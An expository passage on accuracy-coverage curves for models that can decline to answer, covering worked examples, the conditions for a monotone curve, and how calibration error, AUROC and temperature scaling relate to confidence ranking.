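# Non-monotone accuracy-coverage curves as a test of whether model confidence tracks correctness

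## What an accuracy-coverage curve shows

An accuracy-coverage curve is a graph for judging a model that may decline to answer. The horizontal axis shows the share of questions the model answers, starting with those it is most confident about. The vertical axis shows the share of those answers that are right. If confidence tracks correctness, the first answers are the most likely to be right, and accuracy falls as the model answers more questions. Researchers first drew these curves for simple classifiers and now draw them for language models.

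### Answering or declining

In selective prediction, a model answers some items and passes on the rest. This makes sense wherever a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a model that reads a chest X-ray as negative for pleural effusion (excess fluid around the lungs) with a confidence of 0.7. The reading is wrong, but the system requires a confidence of 0.8, so it withholds the reading and a doctor can look at the scan instead.

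Such a system needs a confidence score, which can be any number that ranks its answers from most to least trusted. For a neural network that sorts inputs into classes, the usual choice is the highest softmax probability. The network's last layer turns its raw outputs into one positive number per class, with all the numbers summing to one, and the largest serves as the score. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) pointed out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that only the ordering matters, so the score can be useful even if it is a poor probability. They also tried a second score, which measures how much the output varies when the network is run many times with random units switched off. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they used each score to select the 60% of images the network would answer. The error rate on the selected images was 10% with the softmax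 score and more than 20% with the other score.

There are more ways to get a confidence score from a language model. *MedJev* (2026), on medical decisions, uses the probability the model assigns to its chosen class. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) includes a score based on agreement. The model solves the same mathematics problem three or five times, and the score is the share of solutions that reach the majority answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) bases its score on a second model's disagreement with the first. Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence, as Jiang, Fu and colleagues did in *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026). They had language models list five possible diagnoses for a patient and state a confidence for each.

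Whatever its origin, the score needs a threshold, the confidence below which the system declines. Write $N$ for the number of items, $s_i$ for the score on item $i$, and $\tau$ for the threshold. Coverage is the share of all items that the system answers:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of items with } s_i\ge\tau}{N}$$

Selective accuracy is the share of answered items that are right:

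$$\text{selective accuracy}(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of right answers with } s_i\ge\tau}{\text{number of items with } s_i\ge\tau}$$

Lowering $\tau$ from above the highest score to below the lowest traces the whole curve. Without ties, each step adds one item and raises coverage by $1/N$, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes. Items with equal scores must enter together. Ties are very common with agreement scores, since a majority share among three samples can take only three values.

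The second formula divides by zero at zero coverage, so authors choose an accuracy value there by convention. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) set it to 0 in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, while Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010) set it to 100% in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*. A point at the left edge of a published curve may therefore not be based on any data.

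### A curve from ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets eight right. The table lists the answers in order of confidence, with a running count. The last column shows what the running accuracy would be if the same answers were in the best possible order, with both errors at the bottom.

| Answers given | Score of the newest answer | Newest answer | Right so far | Coverage | Selective accuracy | With a perfect ranking |
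|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.96 | **wrong** | 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.93 | right | 2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.90 | right | 3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.86 | right | 4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.81 | right | 5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.75 | right | 6 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.68 | right | 7 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.60 | right | 8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
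| 10 | 0.52 | **wrong** | 8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Coverage increases from left to right on the graph (downward in the table), and a useful score gives a falling curve. A curve is monotone if selective accuracy never rises as coverage rises. This curve is not monotone. The second answer is a confident error, meaning a wrong answer with one of the highest scores in the set, and it halves selective accuracy to 0.50 at coverage 0.2. The next seven answers are right and raise it to 0.89 at coverage 0.9. A stretch where accuracy rises with coverage, like this one, is called a reversal.

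With a threshold of 0.85, the system answers five questions and gets four right. If someone raised the threshold to 0.95 to be more careful, the system would answer two questions and get one right, because the higher threshold removes three correct answers and keeps the wrong one.

Many papers turn this curve upside down by plotting selective risk, which is one minus selective accuracy, on the vertical axis. A useful score then gives a rising line, and a reversal appears as a descent. The area under the risk curve, the AURC, is a common summary, and lower is better. Nadeem and colleagues plot accuracy against the share of items the classifier rejects, which gives the left-right mirror image of the accuracy-coverage curve.

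*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) provides a small example from real data. A language model answered 100 items by a vote over four attempts, and a simple statistical model combined seven signals, such as the winning answer's share of the vote, into one confidence score. The language model was right on 47 of the 50 answers with the highest scores, 53 of the top 75, and 62 of all 100. Selective accuracy therefore falls from 94.0% to 70.7% to 62% as coverage increases. But three points make a coarse curve. If one of the three errors in the top 50 had the highest score, a curve drawn answer by answer would start at zero and then rise.

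### The flat line and the ceiling

An accuracy-coverage curve is easier to judge beside two reference curves. Both depend only on full-coverage accuracy $a$, the model's accuracy when it answers every question.

The lower reference is a random ranking. If the scores carry no information about correctness, the items above any threshold are a random draw from the whole set, so their expected accuracy is $a$. With $a = 0.8$, the expected curve is a flat line at 0.8. The curve for any single random ordering will fluctuate around that line, most of all at low coverage, where each point is based on few answers. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) shows a curve much like this reference for one of the methods it compares, with accuracy near 0.52 at every level of coverage. That method's confidence scores are close together, which leaves little to rank by.

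The upper reference is a perfect ranking, with every right answer ahead of every wrong one. As long as coverage $c$ is at most $a$, every answer the system gives is right, so selective accuracy is 1. Past that point, the number of right answers stays at $aN$ while the total number of answers grows to $cN$, so selective accuracy is $a/c$. For $a = 0.8$, it is 1 up to a coverage of 0.8, $0.8/0.9 \approx 0.89$ at coverage 0.9, and 0.8 at full coverage. These are the figures in the last column of the table.

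Jiang and colleagues show that no confidence score can raise selective accuracy above $\min(1, a/c)$, where $a$ is accuracy on the whole sample and $c$ is coverage, because the answered set cannot contain more right answers than it has members or than exist in the whole sample. They use this bound to test feasibility. On the rarest diseases, the eight small language models they examined put the correct diagnosis first in at most 4.6% of cases. If a hospital accepted only the most confident tenth of such a model's diagnoses, at most 46% of them would be right, even if the confidence ranking were perfect.

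*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), which describes IBM's *Jeopardy!* computer for a general readership, draws both reference curves using two imagined systems that each get 40% of questions right. The system with perfect confidence gets 80% right ($0.4/0.5$) when it answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about. The system with no meaningful confidence gets 40% right at any coverage. The goal for the real machine was to answer about 70% of questions and get more than 80% of those right. Even with a perfect confidence ranking, that requires an accuracy $a$ across all questions of at least $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$.

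Real curves mostly lie between the flat line and the ceiling. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance from the ceiling the selective classification gap. In the table, the gap is 0.20 at coverage 0.5, where accuracy is 1.00 for the perfect ranking and 0.80 for the actual one. They stress that some of the gap may be impossible to close. Reaching the ceiling requires a score that identifies every error in advance, which no score can do when outcomes depend partly on chance. A curve can also dip below the flat line, as the one in the table does between coverage 0.2 and 0.4. Over that range, the model's top-ranked answers are less accurate than a random selection of its answers would be on average.

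At full coverage, accuracy depends only on the model's answers, but at lower coverage it also depends on how the confidence score ranks them. For example, *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* uses two different scores to rank the same model's answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. At 20% coverage, accuracy is nearly perfect with one score and close to that of the full set with the other.

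Calibration and AUROC often appear beside these curves. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. AUROC, as applied to confidence, is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table has eight right answers and two wrong ones, which makes sixteen pairs. The right answer has the higher score in nine of them, so the AUROC is 0.56. For the hundred answers in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, it is 0.833.

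### From Chow's reject option to language models

In 1957, C. K. Chow, who was working on machines that read printed characters, proposed that a classifier should be able to reject an input. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) restates the rule in terms of penalties. A wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a right answer has none, and declining has a fixed penalty $r$ between 0 and 1. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected penalty of $1-p$, so the system should answer when $1-p$ is no greater than $r$. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the system should answer whenever it is at least 80% likely to be right.

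Chow's second paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), shows how the error rate of such an optimal system depends on its rejection rate. Nadeem and colleagues report that, in Chow's result, error falls monotonically as rejection rises. They add that Chow's optimum requires exact knowledge of the probabilities, but the estimates used in real applications contain significant error.

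People who built question-answering systems arrived at nearly the same curve in a different way. In the 2002 round of TREC, a series of public evaluations of text-search technology, each system had to give one answer to each of 500 questions and rank its answers by confidence. Voorhees, in *Evaluating the Evaluation*, describes the score as the average of the accuracy on the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on up to all 500. Averaging the selective-accuracy column of the table above gives this score for the ten answers there, which is 0.797 and would be 0.969 with a perfect ranking. Because the ranking affected the score, one system finished ahead of another that had answered 19 more questions correctly.

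El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the risk-coverage trade-off and developed its theory. They studied the best trade-off that any learning method could guarantee, with ordinary classification at complete coverage at one end and error-free answering at the other. (Their diagram has risk on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical, but not all papers do.) In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the curve to deep networks and devised a way to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate under a set limit with high probability. On ImageNet, they could guarantee, with 99.9% probability, an error rate of 2% at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses.

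The curve has become a routine check on whether a language model's confidence score is useful. *MedJev* reports that accuracy "generally" rises as coverage shrinks on its medical benchmarks, which allows for stretches where it does not. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) found very different shapes among models that were current early that year. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose as theory predicts, from 92.7% at full coverage to 98.7% at 30% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro's curve was flat. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell as coverage shrank, from 85.3% at full coverage to 55.1% at 30% and 11.3% at 10%.

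On that evidence, DeepSeek-R1's confidence is not a useful guide to its correctness. Most departures from a steady fall are far smaller, though, and nearly every curve has some. When a curve is drawn one answer at a time, each right answer that comes after a wrong one raises accuracy slightly, so only a perfect ranking yields a curve that never rises. If any rise counted as failure, almost every model would fail the test, including those whose confidence is plainly useful.

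## The exact condition for accuracy to fall as coverage rises

With unlimited data, the small rises in a curve drawn one answer at a time disappear, because each point in the confidence ranking then covers many items, whose accuracy can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Any rise that remains comes from the confidence score, not from chance.

### Marginal and average accuracy

Give each item a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, where 0 is the most confident item and 1 the least. The marginal accuracy $m(u)$ is the accuracy of the items at rank $u$ alone, which are the items a system adds as its coverage reaches $u$. Summing marginal accuracy from 0 to $c$ gives the right answers as a share of all items, and dividing by coverage gives selective accuracy:

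$$A(c)=\frac{1}{c}\int_0^c m(u)\,du$$

To find the slope, multiply both sides by $c$ and differentiate, which gives $A(c)+c\,A'(c)=m(c)$. Rearranging,

$$A'(c)=\frac{m(c)-A(c)}{c}$$

Coverage is positive, so the sign of the slope depends only on $m(c)-A(c)$. The curve rises exactly where the newly added items are more accurate than the average of those already accepted, and falls exactly where they are less accurate. The direction in which marginal accuracy is moving does not affect the sign. If a student has averaged 80 over ten tests and then scores 60 and 70, the average drops both times, even though the second score is higher. The same relation holds between marginal and average cost in economics.

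Accuracy can also be updated one answer at a time. If the first $k$ answers have accuracy $A_k$, the next answer adds $(1-A_k)/(k+1)$ if it is right and subtracts $A_k/(k+1)$ if it is wrong. In the earlier table of ten answers, accuracy was 0.50 after two answers, so the right answer in third place added $0.5/3$ and raised it to 0.67.

The curve is most sensitive at its left end because of the division by $c$. Suppose a batch containing a tenth of all items is 10 points more accurate than the items accepted before it. The batch raises selective accuracy by 5 points if the system had already answered a tenth of the items, but by only 1 point if it had already answered nine tenths.

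### The Confidence Gate Theorem

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states the condition in terms of thresholds. The paper covers systems such as recommenders, advertising auctions and clinical triage queues, which act when confidence is high enough and otherwise fall back on a safe default. Let $S(\tau)$ be the selective accuracy at threshold $\tau$, which is the accuracy on all items that score $\tau$ or more, and let $B(\tau',\tau)$ be the accuracy on items that score at least $\tau'$ but less than $\tau$. The theorem is that $S(\tau)$ never falls as $\tau$ rises if and only if the following condition holds.

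**C2 (no inversion zones):** $B(\tau',\tau)\le S(\tau)$ for every pair of thresholds $\tau'<\tau$.

In other words, no band of scores is more accurate than everything above it combined. Since a higher threshold means lower coverage, a system that satisfies C2 has a monotone accuracy-coverage curve.

For the proof, lower the threshold from $\tau$ to $\tau'$. This merges the band with the items above it. If $w$ is the share of the merged group that scores $\tau$ or more, then

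$$S(\tau')=w\,S(\tau)+(1-w)\,B(\tau',\tau)$$

and subtracting $S(\tau)$ from both sides gives

$$S(\tau')-S(\tau)=(1-w)\,\bigl(B(\tau',\tau)-S(\tau)\bigr)$$

The factor $1-w$ is positive whenever the band contains any items. If C2 holds, the right-hand side is never positive, so lowering the threshold never raises accuracy. If C2 fails for some pair of thresholds, the right-hand side is positive for that pair, and accuracy rises between them. As the band gets narrower, this equation turns into the slope formula above. (Doku writes the band with both end points included, but the proof needs items that score exactly $\tau$ to belong only to the upper group.)

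Doku calls the formal conditions "straightforward" and says "they essentially require that confidence means what it should". That is fair, since C2 nearly restates the definition of a monotone curve and gives no reason why any particular score should satisfy it. Doku sees the conditions as valuable for diagnosis, because a developer can check them on held-out data before deploying a system.

C2 is still more demanding than some other measures of a reject option. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) defines "rejection quality" as the ratio of wrong to right answers among the rejected items, divided by the same ratio for the whole set. A value above 1 means the accepted items are more accurate than the full set, so the curve is above the flat line of a random ranking at that coverage. A curve can pass this test at every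 threshold and still have a reversal. Take three equal bands of items with accuracies of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4, listed from most to least confident. Selective accuracy rises from 0.80 after one band to 0.85 after two, then falls to 0.70 at full coverage.

### Ranking every item correctly

Doku also gives a stronger condition, which applies to individual items. Let $s(x)$ be the confidence score of item $x$ and $p(x)$ the probability that the system's answer to $x$ is right.

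**C1 (rank-accuracy alignment):** if $s(x_1)>s(x_2)$, then $p(x_1)\ge p(x_2)$.

That is, higher confidence never goes with a lower chance of being right. C1 implies C2 because if every item above a threshold is at least as likely to be right as every item in the band below it, then average accuracy above the threshold is at least as high as in the band. C1 is useful only if $p(x)$ is a probability that can fall between 0 and 1. Doku's setup defines correctness as a fixed 0 or 1 for each input. Taken literally, this would make C1 require every right answer to rank above every wrong one, which almost no real score achieves.

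C1 closely resembles a condition from the theory of classifiers that can decline to predict. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) call an uncertainty score "proper" if an input with a lower expected loss always has a strictly lower uncertainty. C1 is looser because it allows ties. A score that is identical for every item satisfies C1, since no two items differ in score, but it is not proper unless all the items have the same expected loss.

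A proper score guarantees a monotone curve. Franc and colleagues prove that accepting inputs in the order a proper score gives, from lowest to highest true expected loss, also gives the lowest possible selective risk at every coverage. When all errors count equally, ranking answers by their true probability of being right therefore gives the highest curve any score can achieve from the information in the inputs. That curve may still be well below the one a perfect ranking would give.

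The monotonicity requirement is older than Doku's theorem. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2021) defined "monotonic selective risk" for models that predict a number, and required it within every subgroup of people. The paper's proofs use an analogue of C1. Under their assumptions, the uncertainty score equals the true expected squared error for members of each subgroup, so a stricter limit on uncertainty always removes the predictions with the largest expected error.

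### Inversions that leave the curve monotone

C2 is much weaker than C1, because it can hold even when a large part of the ranking is wrong. Doku notes that C2 can hold when C1 fails on a set of measure zero, meaning a set of items with zero probability, and gives the example of a single misranked pair of that kind. This is true but greatly understates the gap.

Suppose the items form three equally sized bands, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The table shows how accuracy changes as coverage rises when a confidence score ranks the bands in different orders.

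| Accuracy of the bands, most confident first | Selective accuracy at coverage 1/3 | At coverage 2/3 | At full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 (correct order) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.733 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.733 |
| 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.733 |

With the order 0.9, 0.6, 0.7, the score ranks a third of the items above another third that is more accurate. Two items drawn at random have a 22% chance (two in nine) of coming one from each of these bands, and so of being misranked. The curve is still monotone, because running accuracy is 0.75 before the last band and adding items with an accuracy of 0.7 lowers it. The curve would rise over the last band only if that band were more than 75% accurate.

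At a coverage of two thirds, this misranking lowers selective accuracy to 0.75, from the 0.80 that the correct order would give, and the loss cannot be detected from the shape of the curve.

The order 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 has its inversion at the top, and the curve does show it, because selective accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75 before falling to 0.733.

Even a ranking that is mostly backwards can produce a monotone curve if its first items are accurate enough. Suppose the most confident tenth of answers are all correct, the next four tenths are 50% accurate, and the remaining half are 60% accurate. Selective accuracy is 1.00 at coverage 0.1, falls to 0.60 at coverage 0.5, and stays there. The curve never rises, even though the less accurate group comes first in the lower nine tenths of the ranking.

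The two ends of the curve differ in how far marginal accuracy can climb before it passes the running average. At very low coverage, the average consists only of items near the current rank, so if marginal accuracy increases from the start, the curve rises at once. At higher coverage, the average still includes the accurate early items, while marginal accuracy may have dropped well below it. Marginal accuracy can then recover a long way without making the curve rise. If it does pass the average, the division by $c$ makes the rise shallower than it would have been near the left edge.

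Plotting $H(c)=c\,A(c)$, the share of all items that the system answers correctly, against coverage shows how much freedom C2 leaves. Marginal accuracy is the slope of this graph at $c$, and selective accuracy is the slope of the line from the origin to the graph at $c$. If marginal accuracy never rises, the graph is concave. For a monotone accuracy-coverage curve, only the slope of the line from the origin has to keep falling. *Inequalities and bounds for expected order statistics from transform-ordered families* (Arab, Lando and Oliveira, 2024) calls a function with this property "anti-star-shaped". All concave functions that start at zero have it, and so do many functions that are not concave.

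Arab and colleagues also describe the matching classes of probability distributions, which apply here because dividing $H$ by full-coverage accuracy gives the distribution of confidence ranks among the right answers. This distribution has a "decreasing density" if marginal accuracy never rises, and a density that is "decreasing on average" if selective accuracy never rises. They point out that the second, wider class includes distributions whose density rises in places.

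With unlimited data, by contrast, a reversal proves misranking. If the curve rises at coverage $c$, the items being added are more accurate than $A(c)$, the average accuracy of the items already accepted. Some of the accepted items must have a chance of being right no higher than $A(c)$. They have higher confidence than the new items but a lower chance of being right, so C1 fails. In a finite sample, a rise can also come from luck. A monotone curve does not prove that the ranking is correct, because it is compatible with every inversion described above.

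Finding the score with the lowest area under the risk curve (AURC) would test ranking much more strictly. Franc and colleagues study a substitute for the AURC that is easier to optimise. When no two scores are equal, the AURC is at least as large as the substitute and at most twice as large. They prove that any score that minimises the substitute's expected value ranks inputs correctly, except on a set of probability zero, where misranking makes no difference.

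### A check on hospital records

Doku tested the conditions on MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). The task was to assign each of 10,000 hospital encounters to one of 12 care pathways. The confidence score combined the best pathway's lead over the runner-up with the share of the best pathway's relevant features that appeared in the record.

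Doku divided the scores into five zones and measured accuracy in each. The first three columns below give those results, and adding one zone at a time gives the last two.

| Confidence | Encounters | Accuracy in the zone | Coverage so far | Selective accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82–1.00 | 233 | 0.939 | 0.023 | 0.939 |
| 0.65–0.82 | 424 | 0.861 | 0.066 | 0.889 |
| 0.47–0.65 | 869 | 0.648 | 0.153 | 0.752 |
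| 0.30–0.47 | 2,913 | 0.359 | 0.444 | 0.494 |
| 0.12–0.30 | 5,561 | 0.231 | 1.000 | 0.348 |

Accuracy falls from each zone to the next, so there are no inversions between zones. Comparing neighbouring zones is stricter than C2 in one way, because it would flag the sequence 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 even though the accuracy-coverage curve is still monotone. It is also coarser, because accuracy could rise and fall within a zone, and the lowest zone contains more than half of the encounters.

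Doku's separate results for six thresholds are slightly more detailed. At a threshold of 0.2, which kept 84% of encounters, selective accuracy was 0.387. Together with the zone figures, this implies that accuracy was about 14% for scores below 0.2 and about 27% for scores from 0.2 to 0.3, so the higher scores were more accurate, as expected. The 0.9% of encounters that scored at least 0.95 were 98.6% accurate, so there is no sign of a reversal among the highest scores either.

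The evidence for C1 is much weaker. Doku reports it as verified based on a Spearman correlation of 0.349 between confidence and correctness. This statistic compares the order of two quantities, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no overall tendency to rise or fall together. A value of 0.349 is compatible with a curve that climbs from 35% accuracy to nearly 99% as the threshold rises, although it looks low by comparison.

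Part of the explanation is that correctness has only two values. For an outcome of this kind, Spearman correlation and AUROC are linearly related, as *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant $R^2$ via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (2019) shows. If no two confidence scores are equal and full-coverage accuracy is $a$, the usual formula for the correlation of ranks gives

$$\rho=\left(\text{AUROC}-\tfrac12\right)\sqrt{12\,a(1-a)}$$

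With $a=0.348$, even a perfect ranking has a correlation of only 0.825. The observed 0.349 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71.

The correlation is also low because about 85% of encounters fall in the two lowest zones, where the system is right 23% and 36% of the time. Knowing which of the two zones an encounter is in does little to predict whether the answer is right. If every encounter had exactly its zone's chance of being right, C1 would hold perfectly, because no encounter would have a lower chance than one with less confidence. The formula would still give an expected correlation of only about 0.30. The most accurate zones, which produce the steep left side of the curve, contain too few encounters to raise the correlation much.

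For the same reason, the correlation detects reversals poorly. Suppose the score had ranked the 424 encounters with 86.1% accuracy above the 233 with 93.9%. Selective accuracy would then rise from 0.861 to 0.889 as coverage went from 4% to 7%. This would be a clear reversal among the answers with the highest scores, but the correlation would fall by less than 0.001.

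## How a reversal differs from poor calibration and from weak ranking

Papers on model confidence often report a calibration error, an AUROC or the area under the accuracy-coverage curve instead of the whole curve. Each is related to the curve's shape, but a model can score well on any of them and still have a reversal, or score badly and have none.

### Changing the scores without changing their order

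The curve depends only on how the scores order the answers. In the earlier table of ten answers, the scores run from 0.98 down to 0.52 and average 0.80, which equals the model's accuracy. Raising every score to the fifth power gives scores from 0.90 down to 0.04, with an average of 0.43. The model now looks badly underconfident, but the answers are in the same order, so the curve and its reversal are unchanged. Any strictly increasing function of the score leaves the curve the same, because it keeps larger scores larger.

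A badly calibrated model can therefore have a perfect curve. If a model gives every right answer a confidence of 0.02 and every wrong one 0.01, its curve is as high as possible at every coverage. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classification, likewise separates whether scores can serve as probabilities from how well they rank.

With unlimited data, exact calibration rules out a reversal. If a model is exactly calibrated, then for every score $t$, a share $t$ of the answers with that score is right. Marginal accuracy therefore equals the score, and it falls as coverage rises because answers are added from the highest score to the lowest. So any real reversal means that calibration fails at some score.

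Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of calibration, can miss that failure. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right at a confidence of 0.89, 95 of 100 at 0.86, and 60 of 100 at 0.60. With ten bins of equal width, the answers at 0.89 and 0.86 share a bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.875. The ECE is zero, yet selective accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.875 as coverage goes from one third to two thirds.

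A score can also be well calibrated without separating correct answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy is exactly calibrated and has a flat curve. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar case for a score based on how widely a language model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. On 790 questions, the score had an ECE of 0.182 and an AUROC of only 0.599. Platt scaling, which passes scores through a fitted S-shaped function, cut the ECE to 0.021. This function keeps the scores in the same order, so the ranking was as weak as before.

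*Chinese Decision* (2026) reports the opposite case in a family of three language models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. The largest model had a higher ECE but was the best of the three for deciding which cases to pass on. When each model withheld the least confident 20% of hard decisions, the largest was right on 94.7% of the rest, compared with 93.2% and 92.5% for the smaller two.

Some evidence seems to point the other way. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined predictions of 25 clinical conditions. Where calibration error was high for patients who had the condition, usually the rarer class, performance became noisy and unstable as the model declined more cases. But the study compared different conditions, not the same scores before and after rescaling, and a condition that is hard to predict could easily have both problems. The study also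 measured calibration separately for each class. If a model overstates its confidence for one class and understates it for the other, correcting each class separately moves some answers past others in the ranking and changes the curve. Only applying the same increasing function to all scores is sure to leave the curve unchanged.

### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot set out to explain the selective classification gap, the distance between a model's curve and the curve of a perfect ranking. They prove that at each coverage $c$ the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

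- Bayes noise is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted items, because the input does not fully determine the right label.
- Approximation error is the extra error that comes from using the actual classifier on those items.
- Ranking error, $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$, is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong items.
- Statistical noise comes from having a limited number of test items, and shrinks with the square root of that number.
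- The last term covers imperfect training and distribution shift, with small additions for tied scores and for errors in setting the threshold.

The ranking term is the one that bears on reversals. With $p(x)$ again the probability that the answer to item $x$ is right, let $A_c$ be the set of items the system accepts at coverage $c$, and $A_c^\star$ the equally large set with the highest values of $p(x)$. Then

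$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c)=\mathbb{E}[p(x)\mid x\in A_c^\star]-\mathbb{E}[p(x)\mid x\in A_c]$$

In the example with 80, 95 and 60 right answers, suppose each answer's chance of being right equals its group's accuracy. The ranking error is $0.95-0.80=0.15$ at a coverage of one third. At two thirds it is zero, because the system has accepted the 200 answers most likely to be right, and their order doesn't affect accuracy at that coverage.

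With unlimited data, ranking error is positive wherever the curve is rising. It can also be positive without a reversal, as with the bands in the previous section whose accuracies were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7.

The five terms are more useful as a list of causes than as a sum. As the paper describes them in words, Bayes noise and approximation error add up to the selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap. The bound would hold without the ranking term, so the terms overlap. The paper's formula for approximation error also differs from its verbal description. For a classifier that always answers "yes" to questions where "yes" has a 30% chance of being right, the formula gives an approximation error of zero. The bound then fails, because at a coverage of 0.3 the gap is 0.7 while the terms listed before statistical noise add up to only 0.3. Using the verbal description instead repairs the bound.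 Neither problem affects the definition of ranking error.

### What temperature scaling does to the order

Temperature scaling is the most widely used way to recalibrate a trained network. It divides the network's raw outputs, called logits, by a constant $T$ before the softmax turns them into probabilities. This does not change the predicted class, but a $T$ above 1 makes the network less confident.

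With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, and dividing by $T$ keeps a larger difference larger. The order therefore cannot change, as *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes for questions with two options. With more classes, confidence also depends on how far each of the other classes is behind. If $d_j$ is the distance of class $j$ below the top logit, the confidence is

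$$s_T=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all classes except the top one. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes. Input A has two rival classes, both 1 below the top. Input B has one rival 0.1 below and another 3 below. At $T=1$ the confidences are 0.576 for A and 0.512 for B, so A comes first. At $T=3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, so B comes first. Raising $T$ adds more weight to A's two rivals than to B's, one of which was nearly level with the top class to begin with.

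In practice the effect on the gap was tiny. The table shows Rabanser's results for Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs in 196 classes. It lists the gap averaged over all coverages for two networks, each with its original softmax scores, with temperature scaling, and as an ensemble that averages five separately trained copies.

| Network | Method | ECE | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Original scores | 0.110 | 0.176 |
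| Small convolutional network | Temperature scaling | 0.025 | 0.177 |
| Small convolutional network | Ensemble of five | 0.025 | 0.159 |
| ResNet-18 | Original scores | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| ResNet-18 | Temperature scaling | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| ResNet-18 | Ensemble of five | 0.025 | 0.022 |

For the small network, temperature scaling and the ensemble reached the same ECE, but only the ensemble reduced the gap. Rabanser and Papernot report the same pattern for the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's language model Gemma 3. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE but left the gap unchanged, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both. They attribute the improvement to the ensemble's better ordering, but some of it may come from changes in the answers themselves. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025)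 cites work suggesting that ensembles mainly improve predictions and may not be crucial for estimating uncertainty.

Temperature scaling could reorder many pairs of inputs, because two inputs change places whenever their confidences cross at a temperature between 1 and the chosen $T$. Rabanser and Papernot also argue that it can reorder only a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs, since the confidences of two inputs are equal only at isolated temperatures, but this does not limit how many pairs cross within that range. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) found that risk-coverage curves based on softmax scores vary with the scale of the logits. It calls this "disturbing", since someone could make a confidence score look better or worse by changing the scale, without affecting accuracy. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ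 Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports the AURC before and after temperature scaling for this reason. The evidence for a small effect therefore comes from experiments at temperatures fitted for calibration, and a slight reversal in a problem with many classes could appear or vanish after scaling.

Other recalibration methods change the curve by creating ties. Histogram binning gives all the scores in a range the same value, which discards their order. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), one form of it gave the best calibration overall but lowered AUROC in most cases. Isotonic regression, which had the best AUROC in that comparison, fits the non-decreasing function closest to the data, so it merges scores where accuracy falls as confidence rises. In the 80, 95, 60 example, it would give the top 200 answers a shared confidence of 0.875. The reversal would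 disappear because those answers could only be added to the curve together. A system that picked 100 of them at random would be right 87.5% of the time on average, compared with 80% for the original top 100.

### What AUROC averages away

A strictly increasing rescaling of confidence changes neither the curve nor AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC to calibration measures for this reason, since language models often state confidence on the wrong scale and agreement scores can take only a few values. But AUROC condenses the whole ranking into one number.

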